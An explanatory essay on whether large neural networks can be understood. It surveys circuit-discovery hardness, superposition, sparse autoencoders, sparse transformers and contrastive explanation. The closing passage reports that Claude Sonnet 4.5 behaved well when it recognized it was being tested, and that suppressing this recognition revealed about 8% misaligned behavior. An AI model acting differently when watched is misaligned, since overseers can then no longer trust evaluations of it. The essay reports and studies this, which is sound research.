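Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains what he calls pockets of reducibility, and he thinks the laws of nature describe such pockets. But he doubts whether the pockets in neural networks will concern anything people care about. The longer paper argues that almost all cellular automata have a coarse-graining at a large enough scale, but this can't settle the question for neural networks. An automaton applies one short rule everywhere and each cell depends only on its neighbors, whereas a network has a different weight on every connection,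 and in many layers each unit takes input from thousands of others. The automata still show that irreducible details don't by themselves rule out a useful summary.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Suppose a compact explanation does exist. Someone still has to find it, and computer scientists have studied how long that could take.

A neuron is a unit that computes one activation, such as h₁ in the spam filter, and a circuit is a set of connected neurons that together produce a behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, formalize the search for circuits as two queries. The local query is whether, for a given network, input and number *u*, some circuit of at most *u* neurons produces the same output on that input as the whole network. In the global query, the circuit must match the network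 on every possible input.

In the spam filter, an email from a known sender with no exclamation marks gives h₁ = 0 and a score of −0.4. Removing h₁ doesn't change the score, so a circuit through h₂ alone answers the local query for that email. It doesn't answer the global query, because with three exclamation marks the circuit gives −1 and the full network gives 1.

Checking every candidate soon becomes impossible, since a network of 1,000 neurons contains about 3 × 10⁴¹ different sets of 20. Algorithms can often avoid such a search, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that both queries are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can answer them for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

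Adolfi and colleagues prove this by converting a known hard problem into a network. The problem is to decide, from a list of who knows whom at a party, whether there are *k* guests who all know one another. From any such list, they build a four-layer network with one neuron per guest, one per pair of guests who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that the network has a circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons exactly when the party has such a group of *k* guests. For a group of four, that is 12 neurons. A fast method for finding circuits would therefore solve the party problem fast, along with thousands of others for which nobody has found a fast method.

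Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. The same paper rules out any fast method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and any family of fast methods that can come within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses. Ruling out a method that always came within, say, twice the smallest size would need a separate proof. Under further standard conjectures, the paper also rules out fast methods that are wrong in a small number of cases, fast methods that are right with high probability, and methods that are always right and usually fast.

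In a follow-up, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi and colleagues extended the analysis to many other queries, such as finding neurons whose removal changes the output. Most were also hard, even for shallow networks. They also proved that the global query belongs to a harder class than the local one, which they think partly explains why researchers keep finding circuits that match a network on test inputs but fail on others.

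Cognitive scientists had hoped to find theories of the mind more easily by studying networks than by studying brains, because they can inspect and change every number in a network. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this access doesn't make questions about a network quick to answer, and that theories inside a network, if there are any, could be as hard to discover as theories about the world.

### Worst cases and trained networks

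These worst-case proofs show that every fast method fails on some networks. The networks in the proofs have weights chosen to encode a puzzle about parties, and nobody has shown that training produces anything similar.

Training a network poses a problem roughly as hard as the local circuit query. Even with three neurons, deciding whether any weights let the network classify a set of examples correctly is NP-complete. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) proved that training two-layer networks stays hard even when the number of values in each input is fixed. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of weights every day. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that the three-neuron result doesn't make every practical case hard, but does mean that the existence of good weights doesn't guarantee finding them.

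Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to whether people can read something. People often choose decision trees because they are easy to follow. Yet *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) shows that, even for decision trees, finding the smallest set of input values that is enough to fix the model's decision is NP-complete.

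The comparison with training is limited because engineers don't need the best possible weights and can measure how good theirs are by testing the network on new examples. Someone with a candidate circuit can check just as easily that it works on a given input, but they can't easily check that it works on all inputs or that no smaller one exists.

Adolfi and colleagues show that accepting a less demanding explanation sometimes makes a problem tractable. For example, a fast algorithm can find what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behavior on a given input and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, though the others may be unnecessary. They think a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time as long as the behavior barely changes, works as well as it does because it suits this easier problem.

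Such one-at-a-time searches are known to miss neurons that can only be removed together. If two neurons cancel each other out, removing either one changes the output but removing both does not, so the search keeps both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this weakness with search methods that have provable guarantees.

Another way to handle the local circuit query is to translate it into a standard problem called satisfiability, which can be done efficiently. Satisfiability is hard in the worst case, but existing programs solve it reasonably well in practice. This approach doesn't work for the global query.

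Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with one another and many of the circuits they find turn out to be unfaithful. That is a reason for caution, although poor methods would also disagree on an easy problem. The hardness results are good evidence against a general-purpose circuit finder with guarantees, but weak evidence that any particular behavior of a real network is impossible to explain.

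### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If many circuits in a network produce the same behavior, a search is more likely to find one of them. But then it's unclear in what sense that circuit is the explanation.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then tried both of the usual ways of explaining a network.

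One way is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The researchers deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in all.

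The other way is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, and not both" or as "only the first is 1, or only the second is", and these use different intermediate steps. To test whether a group of neurons carries out a given step, the researchers replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements in total.

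The researchers repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes. As the middle layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

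Some of these multiple explanations are less of a problem than they seem. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, but a reader who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses can ignore the difference. A network may also have two circuits that do the same job, and a good explanation would mention both. Neither point resolves the conflict between the two XOR algorithms.

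### Narrowing the candidates

Intervening on the network can rule out some explanations, because one that matches the network's outputs may still predict the wrong result when someone changes an activation. But the 159 placements had passed every intervention of the kind that Méloux and colleagues tried, so interventions of that kind aren't enough to identify one explanation. Choosing the simplest didn't single one out either, and the researchers question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

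Méloux and colleagues consider stricter criteria more promising. Under a standard called causal abstraction, an explanation has to account for all the network's internal states, and anyone who leaves out a component has to show that it makes no difference. Many of the 85 circuits might fail such a test, because the researchers ran each one in isolation. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own isn't necessarily what produces the answer when the whole network is running. The researchers propose this standard but don't test how many of their explanations would meet it.

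When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate also fell significantly up to four gates and then leveled off, presumably because a network computing more gates has fewer spare neurons. Large language models do far more than compute XOR, but they are also far larger, and in the experiments larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks may not be representative, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale.

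## The reply that a large system can be understood part by part

Engineers often work out how a program does something from its compiled form alone, a long series of numbers meant for a machine. With enough time, they can understand even an operating system this way, though nobody holds all of it in mind at once. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in a 2022 essay that people could come to understand neural networks the same way.

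### Variables in a program, features in a network

A network has too many possible inputs to go through one by one, so some researchers study toy networks with very few inputs, or explain only what happens near one input. Olah wants an account that covers every input to a full-sized network, as code does for a program.

People can only read code if they know what its variables stand for. The line y = x + 5 is meaningless until someone works out that, say, x is the price of an order and 5 is the delivery charge. Reverse engineers usually have no variable names to go on. They see a long row of memory cells and have to decide where each variable begins and ends, and what it holds. Memory is high-dimensional, since even 100 bytes can be in about 10²⁴¹ states. But reverse engineers don't have to go through those states, because they can understand each variable separately.

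In a network, activations take the place of memory, so Olah concludes that people have to divide them into pieces they can understand independently. Each piece, called a feature, is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (a fixed mix of them). Once people know the features, they can read each weight as the effect of one feature on another.

Olah considers this more basic than modularity, the division of a network into separate working units. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but he calls the thought of a program without meaningful variables "terrifying".

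He writes that people often want simple answers from interpretability, but they should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no fixed recipe to follow. He expects a long account made of pieces that are each short enough to understand. The compression argument therefore does not apply to his position, because it rules out an account that one person can hold in mind.

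One weakness in the comparison with software is that programmers arrange memory conveniently partly because they have to work with it themselves, and nobody does that for a network. Olah answers that tidy layouts also suit the hardware, and that something similar happens in networks. Operations such as replacing negative values with zero act on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. Sometimes they do, but he admits that many neurons can't be understood this way.

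### Counting the descriptions

Suppose a system has 30 variables, each of which is either on or off. It has 2³⁰ possible states, or about 1.07 billion. If every variable acts independently, 30 descriptions cover all of those states. If each pair of variables also has a joint effect, the 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs need descriptions too, for a total of 465. Adding every group of three brings the total to 4,525. If groups of every size have their own effects, the total exceeds a billion.

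In a large network, even the pairs of features are a problem. A million features described in ten words each would take about 700 hours to read at 238 words a minute. But they form about 500 billion pairs, and reading ten words on each pair would take about 40,000 years, far longer than reading a terabyte of raw weights. If each feature interacted with only ten others, there would be 5 million interacting pairs, and reading about the features and these pairs would take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time reading.

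*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a network's activations decomposable if they divide into features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features. Decomposability would justify describing a million features one at a time. But it doesn't determine how many interactions there are between features, and the length of the full account depends mostly on that number.

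### Systems whose parts mostly keep to themselves

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently, and over a long period it depends on the others only through their totals or averages.

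His example is heat in a building whose thick-walled rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and the room next door has two at 20 and 24. Each room soon evens out, one at 20 degrees and the other at 22, and then both drift slowly toward 21. The average temperature of each room is enough to forecast the slow drift.

Simon allowed that some complex systems may lack this structure. He suspected that they would largely escape our understanding, because working out their behavior would take more memory and calculation than we are capable of. If so, the systems that people have understood are a biased sample, so their number is weak evidence that networks are also decomposable.

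Society is difficult to understand part by part. *Complex systems* (2011), a post on the blog Understanding Society, points out that labor unions and business lobbies affect politics without being contained in the state, and that the same lobby can influence both a government agency and a healthcare company. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a weight in an ordinary neural network can likewise belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

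In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) defends explaining networks by breaking them into parts, but concedes that complex networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which what each component does depends heavily on many others. Explanations might then cover only small subsystems or toy models, much as they do in neuroscience today. Where decomposition fails, he suggests studying the overall pattern of connections instead.

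The best early evidence that a large system can be understood part by part comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, recounts how Olah and his collaborators traced the way it detects curves. Neurons in the first layers respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and early curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, yet a few sentences can describe its algorithm. One of the researchers then set a blank network's weights by hand to follow the same algorithm, and the new network's responses closely resembled the original's.

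Kästner and Crook use this case to answer the objection that networks have too many weights to explain. The same patterns recur many times, so one description can cover many weights. The hand-built copy is unusually strong support because it shows that the short account left out little that mattered for detecting curves. But 50,000 weights is only about 1% of InceptionV1. Curves are also a favorable case, since a detector for one angle works much like a detector for another, while arbitrary facts about balloons don't repeat in this way.

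### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur in tiny networks, which they trained to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

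The pentagon can be drawn on a sheet of paper as five arrows of length 1, one for each feature, spaced 72 degrees apart. The next layer checks for a feature by measuring how far the activations point along its arrow. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the result is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each result and replacing negative values with zero leaves only feature 1.

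Now suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. The measurements are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and isn't active. The same filtering leaves only feature 2. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, works far better in high dimensions. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks roughly simulate much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron. They also warn that it's very unclear how much of what they found in toy networks carries over to real ones.

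Superposition would explain why individual neurons are hard to read. Networks could still be explained by recovering the separate features that overlap in those neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two stages. The encoder takes a layer's activations, written as a list of numbers *x*, and calculates how strongly each feature is present:

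fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and these directions make up the dictionary. Training sets them along with the encoder's weights eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ. It tries to make the following quantity small:

(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

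The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The second term is the sparsity penalty. It discourages using many features at once, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ.

Suppose a layer has two activations, with values (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the constants, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ. The penalty favors the description with one feature, which is also the right description if the network uses the third direction to represent something, such as Korean text.

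In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and focused on one with 4,096 features.

One of those features responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the model's training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. When the researchers removed the feature from the model's activations, its predictions of Arabic text got worse, so the model was using the feature. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, which helps answer the worry that this kind of method finds a different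 explanation every time.

Bricken and colleagues chose this feature partly because a computer can recognize Arabic letters, which makes it easy to test. Rabiza notes that a human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features substantially easier to interpret. But even the Arabic feature is incomplete, because it failed to respond to some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature responded instead.

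The researchers also had no good way to tell whether an autoencoder was working. They first tried measuring description length, looking for the dictionary that minimized the total information in the autoencoder and the data. But the features in dictionaries that scored well did not reliably make sense to people, so they used several rougher checks, including looking at the features. This is direct evidence that the dictionary that gives the shortest description can differ from the most readable one.

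These results date from 2023 and come from a very small model. Researchers have since applied autoencoders to much larger models, where the main concern is how much of the model's behavior the reconstruction misses. The method assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions. If a network represents something in another way, an autoencoder may still produce a neat list of features that doesn't match how the network works.

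### Whether people could understand every part

Dividing a network into its true parts would not be enough if people couldn't understand those parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability makes this problem hard to avoid. It requires an explanation to be about the network itself, rather than the product built around it, and to refer to things that really exist inside the network. The explanation must also trace the causes step by step from input to output and make claims that a test could prove wrong. The formula 1.8·a − 4.4·b for the spam filter fails because it skips the middle layer. An explanation in familiar terms also fails unless those terms describe things inside the network.

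The strong form of their principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important about a network's behavior, given plenty of time, good explanations and tools to extend their memory. It would be false if even one important part of the behavior relied on an alien concept that people couldn't understand with all that help. The weak form would be false if most of the behavior relied on such concepts.

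Either form would be hard to disprove. Researchers could show that a concept matters by removing it and watching the behavior change. But they would also have to show that nobody could ever learn the concept, and today's failure might only mean that nobody has explained it well yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for explanations that a test could refute, but their own principle isn't precise enough to be refuted by a test. They say it needs formal definitions, including one for "most" of a network's behavior. If researchers agreed on a measure and a large share of behavior stayed unexplained despite better methods, that would be evidence against the weak form, though it wouldn't disprove it.

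Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect concepts that people fundamentally cannot grasp. Biologists have repeatedly had to invent concepts for unfamiliar systems, and Kästner and Crook expect interpretability researchers to do the same. That is a reasonable ground for trying, but biology's successes may be another biased sample of the kind Simon's remark suggests. Explanatory optimism also concerns how difficult the concepts are, not how many there are. A network could consist entirely of concepts a child would understand and still have too many for anyone to learn.

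### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers could also train a network to have readable parts from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this for a long time by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, before giving up. Preventing superposition did not stop neurons from responding to unrelated things.

They explain why with the example of a network that has one on-off neuron and must predict what follows each of four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D. If the neuron turns on only for A, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings.

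In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread a concept across many neurons.

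They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it well, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

In one task, a text opens with a single or double quotation mark and the model has to close it with the same kind. The full circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry values between layers) and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The copied signal determines which mark the model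 writes.

Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In simplified numbers, two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0.15. Two among 20 tokens average 0.1, which is below the threshold and the same as one among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The explanation is fruitful because it predicted behavior that nobody had observed.

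The researchers also removed each circuit and left the rest of the network in place. Performance dropped sharply, so the network depends on these circuits. The researchers still don't think these checks are enough for full confidence in the circuits.

Even these readable networks aren't made entirely of cleanly separated parts. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and there are another 1,217 from components that the researchers left out of their description. They doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without already knowing which task to look for. On more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread across several nodes.

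A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, which fits Wolfram's expectation of a trade-off. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. So the trade-off isn't fixed, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

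Gao and colleagues see two ways around the heavy computation that sparse models need. One is to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in bigger dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between their activations, covering only a narrow but important kind of behavior, such as deception. In an early trial, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar trial on another task had a weaker effect. They accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

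*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested whether people can explain such networks one weight at a time. Olah's argument implies that they should be able to once they know the features. The paper examined OpenAI's sparse coding model, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense language model. It reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models have individual explanations, unlike those in dense models. That fraction includes the zero weights, which need no explanation and make up 99.9% of the weights in the sparsest models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights also had explanations, which is more informative. But 10 million such weights, explained in ten words each, would fill 1,000 books of 100,000 words. One person could read them in about three and a half years of full-time work,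 but could not hold them in mind.

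## The reply that an explanation need not be short or complete to be useful

An explanation of a network's weights that filled a thousand books would be a failure if the aim were for one person to understand the whole network, but some people have other aims. They may want answers to particular questions, which can involve few facts even in a huge system. Others study broad properties of a network, such as whether its answers are honest, without examining individual weights. Still others are willing to have a computer read the explanation, which makes its length matter much less.

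### Why this rather than that

Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that many why-questions mean "Why this rather than that?", even when the alternative is unspoken. He once asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor, and the boy said he was full. That may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but not why he threw it rather than leaving it on the plate, which is what his father wanted to know.

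Lipton explains why one thing happened rather than another by finding a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. For example, Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, because only Jones had syphilis. This is a good answer even though it leaves out the many causes the two men share and would not have let anyone predict Jones's illness, since most people with syphilis never develop paresis.

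The original spam filter gave a score of 1 to an email with three exclamation marks from a known sender. The same email from a stranger would have scored 5.4, so the score was 1 rather than 5.4 because the sender is in the address book. It was 1 rather than 2.8 because the email didn't have a fourth exclamation mark. Both explanations are correct, and each gives a single fact without listing any weights. The output of a network with a trillion weights can be explained this briefly too, when one difference between two inputs accounts for the difference between their outputs. Such explanations don't describe how the network gets from the input to the output.

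Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts much of the compression argument but points out that people explain themselves to each other all the time without mentioning their neurons. For example, an employee might explain being late by saying that the bus didn't come, and a boy might explain eating his brother's dessert by saying that his brother had stolen a sausage from him.

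The boy could also have said that he was hungry, which might be just as true, but he knows from the situation that his mother wants a justification for taking his brother's share. Sarkar draws on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people ask for explanations with a contrast in mind, select a few causes from a possibly infinite number, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Someone who asks a large model "why did you do this?" may not give it any of that context, so Sarkar thinks users will need new ways to specify what they are asking.

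He doesn't expect a satisfactory explanation for every prediction. He also thinks many low-stakes uses don't need one, and cites interviews and diary studies in which people rarely wanted explanations from the recommendation systems they used every day. This argument is reasonable for film recommendations, but it doesn't help much with high-stakes uses, such as those in hospitals.

### Useful falsehoods and real patterns

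Scientists often explain things with assumptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods. Those in the gas law highlight something real gases have in common, and for many purposes the error makes no difference.

Angela Potochnik, in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), argues that scientists use idealizations everywhere and mostly have no plans to remove them. Any event has many interacting causes, and human minds are limited, so scientists pick out the causal pattern that interests them and treat the rest as if it were simpler than it is. Researchers with different interests may need different idealizations of the same system.

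The formula 1.8·a − 4.4·b is an idealization of the spam filter, because it treats h₁ as if it were never zero. It is accurate enough for someone who only wants to know how the filter scores email from strangers, but it can be wrong about email from known senders. Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know roughly where it fails, such as near the point where a gas turns to liquid. Explanations of large networks seldom come with a comparable account of where they fail.

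Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a simplified description can be partly false and still describe something real. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it bit by bit. The ABAB string with ten exceptions contains a real pattern by this standard. One person may see a simple pattern with many exceptions where another sees a complicated pattern with few. Dennett thought both could be right, and that the choice between them depends on how much error each person can tolerate.

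Dennett illustrated this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. One group of five live cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells away diagonally. Working this out from the basic rule on a grid of 200 by 200 cells would take 16 million cell updates. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only summaries that were exact for every starting row, whereas Dennett was willing to risk some mistakes in exchange for far less computation.

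Dennett thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind. If he was right, "it is trying to pass the test" could be a good explanation of what a network does even if nobody can find a matching circuit. But such an explanation is justified by how well it predicts behavior, so it is least reliable in situations unlike those where people have checked it.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s project behind the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma. Researchers wanted hospitals to admit the patients most likely to die and treat the others at home. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77.

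The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of dying, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the same thing. This is a reasonable inference from the shared data, but they don't report testing it. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which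 they could change the weight on asthma directly.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a model that adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₇(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at, with one for each of the 46 facts and one for each of 10 pairs chosen from a possible 1,035. The score is in log-odds, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, enough to raise a patient's risk of death from 10% to about 23%. The model's AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so making it readable did not worsen its predictions there.

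The asthma graph wrongly showed lower risk, as the old rule had, and a doctor could erase or redraw it. The graphs for chest pain and chronic lung disease also showed lower risk, perhaps for similar reasons, but the rule-based system had not revealed these problems. In the 2017 AAAS abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes that the old networks had learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and that nobody knew because the readable rules didn't include them. One readable rule was enough to stop a dangerous plan, even though it would not have revealed everything wrong with the networks.

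The case also shows a limit of contrastive explanation, which is that someone has to think of the question first. The answer to why asthma patients get lower scores than other patients is short, but the researchers only thought to ask because they were reading through a list of rules. A doctor can look at every graph in a model that has 56 of them, but nobody can look at every part of a large network, and its inputs and internal parts aren't labeled "asthma".

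A second model from Caruana and colleagues predicts whether patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully, but often fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient, and a computer can sort these by size. One patient's predicted chance of returning was 93%, mostly because he or she had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. A reader can get a useful explanation of a prediction like this without reading the whole model. This works because the model only adds its terms together. In a deep network, the effect of one part can depend on thousands of others, so there may be no such list to sort.

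Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds rule-based models, said in the magazine Nautilus that a complex model may have many possible explanations, and asked whether people would just pick the one they wanted to be correct. Méloux and colleagues later found thousands of possible explanations in tiny networks. Asking why a model gave one output rather than another narrows the choice, but the answer still needs a test, such as changing the cited fact and seeing whether the output changes.

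### Starting from high-level properties

Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that AI researchers likewise begin with high-level properties. They favor representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out what each neuron or circuit does.

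In a simple version, suppose a layer's two activations average (4, 1) over a set of honest answers and (1, 5) over a set of answers in which researchers told the model to lie. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (3, −4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction from dishonest to honest, (0.6, −0.8). To score a new answer, researchers multiply its activations by these two numbers and add the results. The honest average scores 1.6 and the dishonest average scores −3.4.

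A new answer with activations (2, 4) scores −2, which is closer to the dishonest average. Researchers can also steer the model, which means changing its behavior by adding the direction to its activations. Adding it twice turns (2, 4) into (3.2, 2.4) and raises the score to 0. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this kind of work has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and has removed dangerous knowledge from them. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. The more basic limitation is that researchers have to choose the property in advance and find good examples of it. If all the dishonest examples were about money, the direction might partly track money. A direction can mislead people in the same way as a neuron that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe in a language model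 called BERT. The neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset.

Even a reliable direction doesn't explain how the network detects that an answer is false, or why it outputs that answer anyway. Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticize compact explanations for leaving out rare cases, and a single direction is a very compact explanation. Their recommendation makes sense if researchers want some control over a property now, but it does much less to show that researchers understand the property.

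### The pragmatic program at Google DeepMind

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with the progress of such work, including their own. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behavior the team now cared about, which involved large models acting over many steps.

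Their new program is to start with a goal that would matter for safety, then pick a measurable task on today's models that would show progress toward it. They call this a proxy task. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model questions and reading the reasoning it writes out, and develop complicated methods only if those fail.

One example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did not need a full account of how the model recognizes a test to do this. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so 8% may not be the true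 rate either.

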